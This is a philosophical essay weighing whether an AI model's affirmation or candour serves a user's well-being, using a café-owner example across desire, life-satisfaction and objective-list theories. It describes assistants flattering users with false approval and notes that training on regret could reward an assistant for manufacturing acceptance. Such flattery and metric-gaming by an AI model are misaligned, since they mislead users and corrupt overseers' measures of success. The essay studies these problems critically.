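Most critics of these theories have focused on how much the informed person has to know. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt requires only "established facts", while Railton requires full information. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) concluded that the approach was unworkable. In his best-known example, an informed person comparing all the first kisses she might have had would have to know what each was like, but after several of them she could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anyone.

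The same difficulty affects whole lives. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the writer Gwern, outlines the two models that Sobel considers. An informed Dana might live through the possible lives one after another and remember them all, but her memories of the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. Or she might forget each life before starting the next, but she could then reach a different verdict in each, with no obvious way to choose between them. Gwern replies that the argument works only if the informed self has to be infallible. If we allow it some error, it can compare lives roughly, as people already do.

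That reply seems right for easy comparisons. A commenter on the post remarks that we can surely rank a day with a good book above a day of beatings by angry baboons. Choices between careers are harder. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles, who is meant to work out which post he would prefer after cognitive psychotherapy. Sobel counts Velleman among the critics who doubted that anyone could have an accurate forecast of every option. Even with only a few options, what a person wants depends heavily on how they picture each one. Dana can vividly imagine a full café on a Saturday or an empty one on a wet Tuesday. Both pictures are realistic, and they may leave her wanting different things.

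Rosati (1995) raises a different worry, that so much information would turn the informed self into someone whose wishes have no authority over the actual person. In a review, Norlin (1995) explains the argument with the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults without knowing how much this hurts them. To understand the hurt, her informed self would need an empathy that she lacks. She may then not care what this more sensitive person wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order it because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. Rosati also doubts that a single informed self could appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity. It would have to adapt so completely to each that it would have no character of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that a self who could appreciate both lives is hard to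 imagine, but not that it is impossible.

Heathwood points out that the informed self could despise the actual person's ignorance and wish them ill. An informed Dana, for example, might be so exasperated by the plan that she wants the actual Dana to learn the hard way. We could stipulate that the informed self wants only what is good for the actual person, but that would be circular, because we would be defining what is good for someone by what a person who wants their good would want.

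Philosophers have been replying to these objections for decades. Rosati argues that full-information theories leave out ideals that conflict with a person's current motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that an ideal can itself be one of a person's motives. If Dana hates criticism but would like to become someone who can take it, her informed self can give weight to that wish. The debate continues, with Zhuang (2025) arguing in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton's theory can hardly meet all the goals he set for it.

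### Only the facts that matter to this choice

A more modest theory would give Dana only the information relevant to her decision. She can learn about local rents without experiencing every possible life. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to full information, and that Rosati herself speaks favourably of ordinary good conditions, in which a person knows the available facts and is free of emotional distress. Murphy also allows that a more modest theory might escape the objections. Some philosophers never required full information. Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis that she imagine the options accurately.

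The modest theory works well in the false-belief version of Dana's story. Williams's example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix petrol with tonic because he thinks the petrol is gin. Correcting him doesn't change what he ultimately wants. Dana, too, is mainly mistaken about how to get what she wants. After hearing about the 30%, she is the same person with the same ambitions, so Rosati's worry about an alien adviser hardly arises.

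The modest theory needs a way to decide which facts are relevant. Loeb (1995) objects that if we count only what the science of a person's own day could tell her, what is good for her would implausibly depend on when she lived. If nobody had yet noticed that a street floods, buying a café there would be good for her until someone found out. A better rule includes any fact, known or not, that would change her choice if she learned it. But this rule makes her good harder to discover, because neither she nor the assistant can list the facts they have missed.

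The modest theory also doesn't fully deal with the version in which the café would take Dana away from her children. The relevant facts include how she would change. After five years as an owner, she might care more about the business and less about evenings at home, and be quite content. Picturing that future now may dismay her. Her later contentment and her present dismay could both be fully informed, and more facts about opening hours wouldn't show which should count. Rosati's problem therefore also arises in a choice that many working parents face.

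### What the assistant doesn't know

Railton's informed self knows everything about Dana's situation, while a real assistant has only the few paragraphs she typed, so its advice against the café is not necessarily better informed than encouragement would be. Its figure of 30% may come from cafés in general, and she may have left out that her aunt owns the building. If the true chance is 45%, the café is worth +12, and talking her out of it leaves her 12 worse off, the same loss as wrongly encouraging her at 30%.

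When the assistant is unsure, helping her find out more may serve her better than giving a verdict. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that her true odds are 50%, and otherwise they are 30%. Her average chance is 35%, so opening now is worth −4 and she should stay in her job. But if she could find out first and open only if the odds were good, she would have a one-in-four chance of a gain worth 20, which averages to +5. If she knew how little the assistant had to go on, she would want it to ask about the rent, or to suggest that she talk to the owner of the last café on the street before she signs anything.

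How the assistant presents its doubts matters too. Brandt excluded the influence of prestige, so if Dana gives up her plan only because the assistant impresses her, she hasn't yet faced the facts that were meant to change her mind. If the assistant sets out its evidence and says where it is guessing, she can correct it with what she knows. This is harder with a quarrel than with a café. If she asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister, the most important missing facts are probably the ones her sister would mention. The assistant can't look those up, and its yes or no would help Dana less than hearing her sister's side.

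## Whether the user's own values and acceptance settle the matter

A better-informed Dana might want things for the actual Dana that the actual Dana would never accept. Suppose she gives up on the café because of a candid reply, and spends the next ten years in her old job convinced that it was the one thing worth doing. An informed-desire theorist could still call those years good for her, because her informed self would have chosen them. Many people find this hard to believe. The philosophers Ronald Dworkin, L. W. Sumner and Valerie Tiberius all give more weight to how a person sees her own life, and each had to explain what happens when she is wrong about it.

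### Benefits that a person has to accept

Dworkin, a legal philosopher whose works on the good life include *Justice and the Good Life* (1990), claimed that nothing improves a person's life unless they endorse it. He contrasted this with the more familiar idea that endorsement is a bonus. On that idea, friendship improves your life even if you don't care about it, and improves it more if you do. Dworkin thought friendship adds nothing to the life of someone who sincerely considers it worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that people are drawn to hedonism by a similar thought, that nothing can benefit them unless they enjoy it. But Dworkin's condition concerns judgement, so a runner who hates every training session can still benefit from them if she thinks they are worth it.

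He used the claim to argue against paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. A government that makes an atheist go to church to improve her life fails, because the services do nothing for someone who sees no value in them. The same reasoning counts against an assistant that corrects its users too forcefully. If it pressures Dana into keeping her job, and she sees no value in the security the job provides, that security does her no good. She can, however, reject advice without rejecting the good behind it. Dana may resent the assistant's remarks about the café's hours and still benefit from staying in her job, because it gives her evenings with her children that she treasures.

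Dworkin's claim supports affirmation less than it seems to. It makes endorsement necessary for a benefit, but not sufficient. In the false-belief version, Dana endorses the café wholeheartedly, but it is still a bad financial risk. The claim also covers only benefits, not harms. Losing her savings harms Dana even if she never accepted that they were at risk.

Critics find the claim too strong. A depressed man may be sure that his friends' affection is worth nothing. On Dworkin's view, their affection does him no good until he changes his mind, though it may be the best thing in his life. A defender could claim only that a good benefits people less when they don't endorse it. But then a good they reject can still benefit them somewhat, so paternalism is no longer self-defeating. An assistant could correct Dana against her wishes and still leave her a little better off.

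### Acceptance that the assistant has produced

Suppose Dana first describes the café as an idea she keeps coming back to. The assistant tells her every evening for three weeks that it is a good idea, and by the end she is certain. The company behind the assistant could defend the replies by pointing out that Dana fully accepts the plan, but she accepts it only because of the replies. If this kind of acceptance were sufficient, an assistant could make almost any plan good for her by praising it for long enough.

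Dworkin faced a similar problem, because some paternalism does win people over. Parents who make a child practise the piano may do her good if she comes to love playing. He allowed for this, but excluded acceptance that came from brainwashing or from methods that weakened the person's ability to judge for herself. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009), a critique of his argument, calls these limits arbitrary. It also objects that he concentrates on people's deepest convictions, though people often hold convictions without much reflection and the law inevitably helps to shape them. An assistant that millions of people consult is in much the same position as the law. A candid reply also shapes what Dana accepts, so the yes can't be disqualified just because it influenced her.

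A better test is whether Dana's acceptance would survive learning how it came about. The pianist can know how her parents got her to practise and still love playing, because she now has her own experience of music. If Dana learns that the assistant praises every plan and her certainty collapses, it depended on the replies, but if it survives because she has since spent a month working in a friend's café, it is her own, even though the replies started it. Acceptance that follows a candid reply passes more easily, since Dana can check the rents and closures herself. The test isn't perfect, because people become attached to a plan and find reasons for it afterwards. Once Dana has signed a lease and told her friends, she may keep defending the café long after she has recognised the flattery.

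### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

Sumner went further than Dworkin and made well-being depend entirely on the person's own verdict. He wanted a theory on which "the subject's point of view on her life is authoritative" about when it is going well (quoted in Plant, 2025, *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*). In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he identified well-being with happiness or satisfaction with one's life, provided that the satisfaction is informed and autonomous.

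He needed these conditions because satisfaction alone can change easily. Social scientists commonly measure it by asking people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, and the British Treasury uses it as the main measure when it appraises policies' effects on well-being. A daily yes might well raise Dana's rating. Plant objects that if well-being consisted in this overall judgement, people could determine how well their lives were going at any time and for any reason, and he doesn't believe well-being is that subjective. He adds that the theory has to value the judgement and not the pleasant feeling that comes with it, because anyone who valued the feeling would have to value all other pleasant feelings too, and would then be a hedonist. So the pleasure Dana takes in a yes matters here only if it changes what she thinks of her life as a whole.

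Sumner's example of uninformed satisfaction is a woman who is happy for years with a partner she believes is devoted to her, when he is deceiving her. After finding out, she may decide that her life wasn't going well even though she was happy, or that the good years were good anyway. Sumner thought this was up to her, so a false belief undermines her satisfaction only if learning the truth would change it. In the closed-café version, the comfort Dana took from the reply counts towards her well-being if she wouldn't mind learning that the assistant calls every failed business a good idea, but not if she would feel cheated.

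The autonomy condition concerns where a person's values come from. Sumner worried about people who were satisfied because they had learned from poverty or oppression to expect little. If Dana learned from three weeks of praise to measure her life by an assistant's approval, hers would be a milder case. Even when both conditions are met, some of Plant's worry remains, because a well-informed and independent person can be satisfied with her life for very odd reasons.

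Plant argues that the life-satisfaction theory is really a desire theory, the one Parfit proposed, which counts only preferences about one's life as a whole. If Plant is right, the number of mornings on which Dana gets her reassurance adds nothing to her well-being on this theory either. But Sumner requires that Dana actually be satisfied, so a life she would choose if she were informed does not benefit her if she hates living it.

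### A plan that fails by Dana's own values

In the version where the café would keep Dana from her children, she may know the odds and be quite satisfied with her life when she signs the lease. But she also wants more time at home, and she hasn't noticed that running the café conflicts with that.

Tiberius's theory fits this case best. In *Books & Papers*, she judges a life by how well the person succeeds, in the long run, at what they care about both emotionally and on reflection. Success depends on the person's own standards, which Tiberius said in an interview for the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Ask a Professor* vary from person to person and can shift over time. One parent may feel she is doing well if she is home for breakfast and at weekends, while another wants to be there every day after school.

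Some invented scores show how a successful café could still be a mistake. Let *k* be the share of importance Dana gives to time with her children, and 1 − *k* the share she gives to having her own business. Each option gets a score from 0 to 10 on each value, by her own standards. Tiberius's theory doesn't depend on such a formula, and real values don't come with numbers, but the arithmetic makes the conflict easier to see.

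| Option | Time with children | Own business | Total | Total if *k* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her job | 5 | 0 | 5*k* | 3.5 |
| Café open all day | 1 | 8 | 8 − 7*k* | 3.1 |
| Café open for lunch only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

If *k* is 0.7, the all-day café does well as a business but leaves her worse off than her job would. She accepted the plan, but that doesn't change this, because she was thinking about only one of her values at the time. An assistant that praised the business plan, even accurately, would not correct her mistake.

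The assistant doesn't know *k*. The all-day café beats her job if *k* is below two-thirds, so to judge between those two options the assistant would need a fairly precise idea of how much the children matter to her. But the lunchtime café beats the all-day one whenever *k* is above three-sevenths, or about 0.43. So the assistant can be very unsure about her priorities and still see that shorter hours are worth mentioning.

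In *Helping Friends*, Tiberius (2014) offers a theory to guide people who want to help each other. Her example is a friend she calls Liam, who is about to marry a controlling and unappreciative man. She finds the usual theories of little use here, though she doesn't claim they are wrong. Giving Liam more of what he wants won't help if he wants the wrong things, and advice based on goods he doesn't care about will sound condescending. She suggests looking at what Liam values now, and at how he could develop values that are easier to sustain and achieve, that suit him emotionally and that he would accept on reflection. Helpers should also consider their own position, including how well they understand him and whether they can help without being bossy.

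The same remark can therefore help or hurt, depending on who makes it. Liam's therapist can probably be blunt. His mother has never really accepted that he is gay, so he would suspect her motives, and she will probably help most by saying nothing. His friends might find a way to talk about how the relationship affects what matters to him. An assistant has no family history with Dana, but it hasn't known her for years either, and she has some reason to suspect its motives if its maker earns more when she keeps coming back. The difficulties Tiberius describes for friends who want to help are not unique to her view of well-being, as a review of her book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes.

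In Dana's case, a question would probably work better than a verdict. If she said earlier that she wanted more time with her children, the assistant could write, "You told me you wanted more evenings at home. With these hours you'd be at the café until seven, six days a week. How do you see that working?" This gives her a fact and one of her own aims to weigh for herself. If she didn't, the assistant shouldn't assume she wants this, but it could ask what else she wants from the next few years.

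To check whether an assistant is imposing its own values, one could change the user's values and see whether the advice changes. If the assistant urges shorter hours on a business owner who is happy with the time she has at home, or brings up the children only when the owner is a mother, the concern about family time didn't come from the user.

### When her values conflict or change

Dana may answer that she has thought about the hours and wants the café anyway. Perhaps *k* is lower than the assistant supposed, or perhaps she is describing the person she would like to be. Tiberius discussed this kind of problem in a 2013 University of Oxford talk, *Benefitting Friends and Idealized Theories of Well-Being*. If a person's good depends on an improved version of her values, helping her might require ignoring her own view of what is good for her. Tiberius thinks a friend may do this under certain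 conditions. An assistant that has read a few paragraphs will rarely know enough to be confident that it should do the same.

Sometimes no schedule will satisfy both values. If the landlord insists on all-day opening and *k* is about two-thirds, the job and the café come out equal, and more facts about the café won't break the tie. Encouragement then does little harm, as long as it doesn't hide what she would be giving up. An honest assistant could tell her that either choice makes sense, that she will miss out on something either way, and that it will gladly help with the one she prefers.

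Running a café could also change what she cares about. If *k* fell from 0.7 to 0.5 over five years, the all-day café would score 4.5 by her new values and the job 2.5, so the café would look better than the job, though the job looked better before she opened. Dworkin's claim is hard to apply here. If her endorsement at the time is what counts, the café years can be good for her even if she later thinks she wasted them. If her last opinion counts instead, changing her mind at seventy could make decades of work worthless.

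Under Tiberius's theory, the values that matter are those Dana could live by over the long run. The theory supports the change if the new values suit her and she can keep to them, but counts against it if she stopped minding about the children only because minding was painful. The lunchtime café scores 5 on either set of values, so it is a good suggestion while nobody knows what she will care about in five years.

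### "Just support me"

Dana might write, "I've decided. Just support me." There is a strong case for doing as she asks. The savings and evenings are hers, and she knows far more about her life than the assistant does. She may already have heard every objection from her sister and her bank, and want someone on her side before she signs. People who have thought a decision through don't have to defend it to every new adviser, and they may never finish anything if they keep reopening it. If living by her own judgement is part of what makes her life go well, an assistant that keeps correcting her harms the well-being it is supposed to protect. Correction can also backfire. *Position* cites research on reactance, the resistance people feel when pushed, and warns that heavy-handed guidance can provoke it.

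The number of users makes the worry about paternalism more serious. A friend who moralises affects a few people, but a company that trains its assistant to steer users towards a good life applies its own idea of a good life to millions of people, many of whom would disagree with it.

Much of this case is about who should decide, and a candid reply leaves the decision with Dana. The assistant can respect her choice, by not obstructing it and often by helping her carry it out, without asserting that it is right. A solicitor can likewise tell her client that she wouldn't sign a lease herself and still draw it up carefully. In the false-belief version, the assistant can help Dana compare coffee suppliers without telling her that the café is a good bet. Her request for affirmation doesn't raise the café's chances from 30% to 80%, so the assistant could say the words she wants but couldn't honestly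 mean them.

"Support" is also vague. Dana may be frightened and want sympathy, or she may want help with the paperwork, or just want to stop arguing. An assistant can give her all of this without validating her plan uncritically. If it mentions the 30% once, drops the subject and then helps wholeheartedly, she gets nearly everything she asked for, lacking only the claim that her plan is sound.

A critic could call even this paternalistic, because the assistant puts its view of what is good for Dana above her own. But a false yes that she didn't ask for is open to the same charge. An assistant that hides the 30% because she seems fragile is managing her beliefs for her own good, and she then has to decide with less information than it had. If she tells an assistant to cheer for her whatever the odds, and understands that it will, she isn't deceived, and refusing would be priggish. Without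 that understanding, her request for support doesn't give the assistant permission to mislead her.

A user's request for affirmation is good evidence of what she wants at that moment, but weaker evidence of which reply would leave her better off, because she makes it without knowing what a candid reply would contain. She may also make conflicting requests, such as "Tell me if I'm kidding myself" on Sunday and "Just support me" at midnight on Wednesday. Since she made both, respect for her autonomy doesn't settle which to follow. If she has learned something or made up her mind since Sunday, the later request should replace the earlier one. If she is only tired, Sunday's request may be the better guide to what she wants from an adviser.

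### Letting users choose the assistant's role

Ashton Anderson, Harsh Kumar, Louis Tay and Karina Vold propose that users make this choice explicitly. In *Position*, they call on AI companies to offer at least one widely accessible mode that aims at long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. Companies could leave the general default unchanged. Users would opt in and choose a role for the assistant, such as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that helps them think through a problem, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any objection using evidence or the user's stated goals, and the user could overrule it, change the goal or switch roles.

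In this mode, the assistant would also look for patterns over time, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty on weak evidence, or disrupted sleep. It could then slow the conversation down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different role, before suggesting outside help. One of the paper's examples is a user who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the situation.

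The proposal answers much of the charge of paternalism because Dana invites the challenge, hears the reasons for it and can ignore it. Objections that appeal to her own goals are close to what Tiberius recommends, and they would give a coach reason to mention the evenings at home. The roles could also separate help from agreement, since a concierge can write to the landlord for her without calling the café a good idea. For this to work, choosing the concierge should reduce the criticism she hears without permitting false praise.

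The paper concedes that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer users, and says these need auditing too. An opt-in mode also doesn't help people who don't opt in. When researchers let participants choose, most picked the affirming AI, so the users who would benefit most from a coach may be the least likely to choose one.

Another problem is that Dana can overrule the assistant just when the coach would help her most, by switching to the concierge at midnight on Wednesday. If the company made switching difficult, it would be overriding her, and the charge of paternalism would return. She could instead decide on Sunday that any switch takes effect the next morning. That is much easier to defend because she chose the delay, though it could still be a nuisance if her circumstances changed on Wednesday.

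It is also hard to know whether such a mode works. The paper suggests following up with willing users days or weeks later and, where researchers have validated the measures, using the results in training. Its examples of good outcomes include reduced regret and sustained progress towards goals. Regret is a risky target because an assistant can reduce Dana's regret either by helping her choose well or by telling her, after the café has closed, that nobody could have known. Training on regret could therefore reward an assistant for producing the acceptance that the company counts as success. Sumner's conditions suggest a partial safeguard, which is to ask Dana about the decision only after she has seen the evidence and knows that the assistant says much the same to everyone. Progress towards goals is harder to fake, but it depends on which goals Dana gave the assistant. A coach that kept her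 to the café's opening date would do well on that measure even if she missed another year of evenings with her children.

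## Objective goods that affirmation can supply or damage

On objective-list theories, Dana's lost evenings with her children could make her life worse even if she never minded. Philosophers disagree about what belongs on the list. Hooker's *Fittingness and well-being* (2024) includes pleasure, important knowledge, deep personal relationships, important achievement, autonomy and perhaps virtue. *The Desirability of the Good*, a defence of the theory in the Journal of the American Philosophical Association, adds health and aesthetic experience, leaves out virtue, and questions whether pleasure belongs.

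The same defence proposes a test for what counts as an objective good. Most people want such a good most of the time, and those who get it welcome it, even if they hadn't wanted it before. Their satisfaction lasts, people who have overlooked the good can come to appreciate it, and those who lose it miss it badly. Hearing that one is right meets some of these criteria, since most people want it and enjoy it. But the satisfaction often fades quickly, which is why the paper excludes revenge. If Dana needs to hear her yes again the next morning, the yes probably isn't an objective good itself, though it may still help her gain one or cause her to lose one.

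### Knowledge and autonomy

To count as knowledge, a true belief must also be justified. An automatic yes is no evidence for Dana's plan, so it adds nothing to her knowledge even when the plan is sound. In the false-belief version, it makes her surer of a mistake. Hooker argues that knowledge about ourselves and the people close to us can matter more than knowledge of less personal matters. If so, it is worse for Dana to be wrong about her talent for business than about the history of coffee. Flattery tends to concern such personal matters. Trivial errors hardly count, so she loses almost nothing by wrongly believing that she chose a good colour for the walls.

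Autonomy, as a good on the list, requires more than making one's own choices, so an assistant that backs whatever Dana decides does not necessarily respect hers. Hooker points out that on an objective-list theory, people who are deluded about facts relevant to their options are not autonomous. Neera Badhwar's Aristotelian theory, which he discusses, requires a disposition to track the truth in important areas of life. Nobody forces Dana to sign the lease, but if she signs because of the 80%, she has less control over her life than she thinks.

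Encouragement can also make people more autonomous. *The Desirability of the Good* mentions people who lack the confidence to make decisions, and who may need support from others before they can appreciate deciding for themselves. Someone whose parents always chose for her could gain a lot from hearing that she had reasoned well when comparing rents. If the praise is accurate and specific, she learns which of her judgements she can trust. She can't learn this from an assistant that praises all her reasoning, and she may come to rely on its approval in place of her parents'.

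### Achievement and friendship

Hooker judges an achievement partly by how difficult and complex it is, how much skill and planning it takes, and how much it benefits others. A café that lasts fifteen years and gives neighbors somewhere to meet would have some value as an achievement. Praise adds none of these qualities and can lead someone to stop working too soon. Suppose Dana shows the assistant a first draft of her menu, with forty dishes and one cook to make them. If the assistant asks how one cook will manage, she cuts the list to twelve and learns something about running a kitchen. If it calls the menu superb, she sends it to the printer and may never notice that she missed a better one, because she thinks the first is fine.

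But affirmation can also help people start. *The Desirability of the Good* describes people who avoid taking on a project out of laziness or fear of failure, and who find once they begin that having a project of their own improves their lives. Encouragement from an assistant could get someone to write a novel in the evenings, where a false start does little harm. By the second draft, the writer needs to know which chapters don't work, and an assistant that keeps praising every page no longer helps.

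According to Hooker, two people in a deep personal relationship know each other very well and have strong, lasting affection for each other. If Dana tells the assistant about a quarrel with her sister and it takes Dana's side, she may come to understand and like her sister less. Cheng and colleagues found that even one sycophantic conversation made participants less willing to repair a quarrel. *The Desirability of the Good* observes that people tend to overlook close family ties while they have them, so Dana may not realise what she is giving up.

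Other people's objections teach us how to get along with them. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the psychologist Anat Perry calls this "social friction". She says we learn from it even though it doesn't feel good, and that people who get distorted feedback instead will know less about how to deal with others.

But not every relationship is worth repairing. Hooker thinks a relationship benefits a person less, and perhaps not at all, if the other person doesn't merit their affection. A woman who asks whether she was right to leave a partner who belittled her may deserve a firm yes. An assistant that recommended reconciliation to everyone would ignore the facts as much as one that always took the user's side, and could do her more harm.

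### Sycophancy as a vice

The philosophers Turner and Eisikovits trace the harms of sycophancy to something like a defect of character. According to a summary of their paper in AI and Ethics, *Philosophical analysis of sycophancy as artificial vice rooted in RLHF* (2026), they draw on Aristotle's distinction between obsequious people, who praise everything in order to please, and flatterers, who do it for personal gain. Turner and Eisikovits class AI systems as obsequious and the companies that profit from them as flatterers.

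They consider the problem "distinctively intractable". They trace it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies people prefer, and think that economic and philosophical constraints make it worse. They also warn that sycophancy may be harder to detect in systems that work with images or sound as well as text. But they end by outlining training methods that might cultivate virtue instead, so they presumably think the problem is very hard but not hopeless.

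A flatterer's vice may not harm the person flattered, for instance when the praised work happens to be good. To show that sycophancy is bad for Dana, we still have to find something she loses. Turner and Eisikovits suggest one such loss when they argue that sycophancy rules out true friendship with an AI. For Aristotle, the best friends value each other's character, and an assistant that approves of whatever Dana does isn't responding to hers.

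This is a loss only if a less sycophantic assistant could have been Dana's friend. Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, doubts that any AI could be, because friendship requires a mutuality and authenticity that AI systems can't display. If he is right, the friendships she stands to lose are with people like her sister.

If moral virtue belongs on the list, list theorists have another reason to doubt that giving users the affirmation they want serves their well-being. Suppose Dana treated her sister badly, and an assistant tells her she was right. She is then less likely to see that she was wrong and make amends, as a good person would. Aristotle thought that being virtuous was part of a person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that his main argument seems to confuse what is good for a person with what is morally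 good. *The Desirability of the Good* leaves virtue off the list because virtuous people too often end up unhappy. A list theorist can therefore say that Dana owes her sister an apology without claiming that apologizing is itself good for Dana, and can still count the friendship it might save as good for her.

### Whether an AI's approval can be recognition

Affirmation brings pleasure, which most list theorists count as a good, and it may also support self-respect. Someone whose family has mocked her ambitions for years may badly need to hear that those ambitions aren't ridiculous. But self-respect doesn't have to depend on being right. Dana can accept that her plan was poor and still believe that her projects matter and that she is capable of better ones. An assistant supports that belief when it acknowledges her disappointment and answers her honestly. Flattery can support it too, but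 only until she realises that she would have received the same praise regardless of the plan's quality.

Approval may also be valuable as recognition, which means seeing what a person has done and valuing it. Recognising good work requires responding to its quality. An assistant that would have approved any plan hasn't responded to the quality of Dana's, so its approval isn't recognition, even if her plan is excellent.

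One objection is that some of the most valuable approval people get has little to do with merit. A grandmother may love every drawing her grandson brings her, however good it is, and he is lucky to have her. But she wouldn't take the same delight in a stranger's drawings, so she is recognising him, if not his talent. An assistant that says "you have a real gift for this" to everyone who asks doesn't recognise Dana or Dana's talent.

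A candid assistant does better, because its approval depends on how good the plan is. But it is still doubtful that this approval counts as recognition if recognition, like friendship, has to come from someone who could value her in return. It might be more like a good mark from an exam-grading machine. The mark is evidence that she did well, and she can be proud of what it measures, but she may still want her sister to see the café.

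Defenders of affirmation can argue that feeling understood is valuable whatever its source. When Dana writes that she is frightened of wasting her savings and ashamed of being frightened, a response that describes these feelings better than she did may bring her relief. People get similar relief from writing in a diary, even though a diary can't understand them. The argument seems right, though incomplete. The relief is a pleasure, and a good description of her fear may also help Dana understand herself, which is a kind of knowledge.

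But this defends acknowledging her feelings rather than approving her plan. A description of her fear has to fit what she wrote, and a good reply would have been different if she had been angry instead of ashamed. Acknowledgment can therefore respond to her in a way that an automatic yes doesn't. A candid assistant could describe her fear just as well before telling her about the 30%. A list theorist who values close relationships will think that Dana also needs to be understood by someone, which is different from feeling understood.

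### Pride in undeserved praise

Mauro Rossi and Christine Tappolet have developed a theory close to hedonism in which well-being also depends on the truth. As Hooker explains it, they take happiness to be a broadly positive balance of emotions, moods and sensory pleasures, and well-being to be happiness that is fitting. On their view, an emotion presents its object as having some value, much as sight presents an apple as red. Fear presents a dog as dangerous, and it is fitting if the dog is dangerous. Pride presents something as a credit to the person who feels it. If the assistant praises Dana's unsound plan and she is proud of it, her pride is unfitting, and as pride it adds nothing to her well-being.

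Whether her pride is fitting depends on what she is proud of. She may have worked on the plan for six months after long days at her job, and pride in that effort fits even if the plan is bad. A candid reply that credits the effort and criticises the plan gives her something she can fittingly be proud of. An uncritical reply doesn't help her separate the merit of her effort from the merit of the plan.

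Hooker thinks the requirement of fit is too strong. He imagines that three hundred years ago, a man called Amir has a sister, Nur, who lives on the other side of the world. Her letters describe a happy family and many friends, and for years he takes great joy in how well her life has turned out. In fact she is lonely and miserable, and he dies without finding out. His joy was unfitting, but Hooker believes it still made Amir's life better.

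Rossi and Tappolet accept something close to this in a footnote. They allow that unfitting emotions can contribute to well-being by being pleasant, and that it is fitting to enjoy a pleasant state. Hooker replies that it is artificial to separate the joy from the pleasure taken in it, and that the concession leaves the requirement with little force. He also doubts that every mood or sensory pleasure presents something as valuable. A bad mood can be about nothing in particular, and it is implausible that enjoying the taste of coffee represents the taste as pleasurable.

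Hooker claims only that non-sadistic pleasures can benefit people without being fitting. He leaves open whether pleasure does any good for Randolph, a vindictive man who rejoices because he wrongly believes that an old rival is miserable. Most of the pleasure Dana gets from being affirmed is innocent enough, but the satisfaction of hearing that her sister deserved to be hurt might not be.

Amir's case is more like that of the closed café than that of the plan, because he had no decision to make about his sister and had good reason to believe her letters. Dana's pride in an unsound plan for a café may lead her to open one, and Hooker himself notes that pride often leads to dangerous overconfidence.

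Pride, unlike Amir's joy, concerns a person's own merits, so even when nothing else depends on it, we can ask whether pride benefits someone more when it fits those merits. Teresa Bruno-Niño imagines Cocoa finishing a beautiful drawing. Cocoa could be proud of it, be glad it exists without feeling anything about herself as its maker, or merely get a pleasant sensation from having drawn it. Bruno-Niño argues that pride benefits her most because it fits what she has done. Hooker thinks any extra benefit comes from how rich and sweet pride feels. On his view, Dana's undeserved pride could feel as good as Cocoa's, and the feeling would then be worth as much. Cocoa would still be better off, because she has also achieved something and knows that she has.

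On all three views, deserved pride leaves a person better off than undeserved pride. The views differ on whether Dana is better off with undeserved pride than with none. Hooker would say that the feeling itself benefits her. Rossi and Tappolet can count only its pleasantness as a benefit, and Hooker doubts that they can separate the pleasantness from the pride.

Hooker also argues that painful feelings don't benefit people just because they fit the situation. He imagines a man who hears that distant cousins are suffering and grieves equally whether the report is true or false. The man has more knowledge when the report is true, but his grief does him no more good. On this view, if a candid reply about the closed café is good for Dana, the benefit must come from what she learns and not from the regret it makes her feel, even if she ought to feel it. The assistant therefore has no reason to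 make the lesson hurt.

### Goods that the user doesn't care about

Critics say that objective-list theories alienate people from their own good by counting things as good for them that they don't care about. Suppose Dana says that she has no interest in knowing why the café failed and only wants some peace. A list theorist who insists that the knowledge would be good for her seems to ignore what matters to her. Many philosophers accept some version of the resonance constraint, on which nothing can make people better off unless they have a favourable attitude to it, or would have one if they were suitably rational or informed.

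*The Desirability of the Good* argues that most reasonable people come to value the goods on the list once they have experienced them, even if the goods seem foreign at first. For example, shy people who never looked for friendship often find that it improves their lives after someone persuades them to try it. The paper accepts that a few people may never value these goods, and it allows people to weigh the goods differently or do without much of one of them.

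This makes part of the dispute testable. If people who receive candid replies are usually glad of them some months later, even when they had hoped for a yes, that would support the claim that such knowledge is good for them. If most of them still wished the assistant had kept quiet, that would count against it. According to the paper, people want knowledge only "up to a certain level", and a full account of one's own failed business may exceed it.

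A hybrid theory avoids the problem by counting knowledge as a benefit to Dana only if she wants it or takes pleasure in it. Hybrid theorists who likewise count pleasure only when its object is worth enjoying would have to say that Amir's joy did him no good, which is hard to believe. A list theorist can avoid both problems by counting pleasure as one good among several. Dana's peace of mind is then good for her, and so is knowing the truth about the café. But the list doesn't assign weights to these goods, so when they conflict, someone still has to judge which matters more.

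### The verdicts side by side

The table shows whether an uncritical yes or a kind, candid reply is better for Dana, assuming she listens to the reply.

| Theory | Sound plan | False belief | Conflicting aim | Closed café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Little difference | Candid reply | Candid reply, if she would miss the evenings enough | Uncritical yes, if it comforts her more and she never doubts it |
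| Simple desire theory | Little difference, unless she wants to have earned the yes | Candid reply, unless she wants the yes very badly | Candid reply, if she wants the evenings more than the café | Uncritical yes, if she wants it more than honesty |
| Informed-desire theory | Little difference | Candid reply, unless an illusion would improve her odds enough | Usually the candid reply | Uncritical yes, if she would still want it knowing it was automatic |
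| Sumner's life-satisfaction theory | Little difference | Candid reply | Candid reply, if noticing the conflict would change how she sees her life | Uncritical yes, if she wouldn't mind learning it was automatic |
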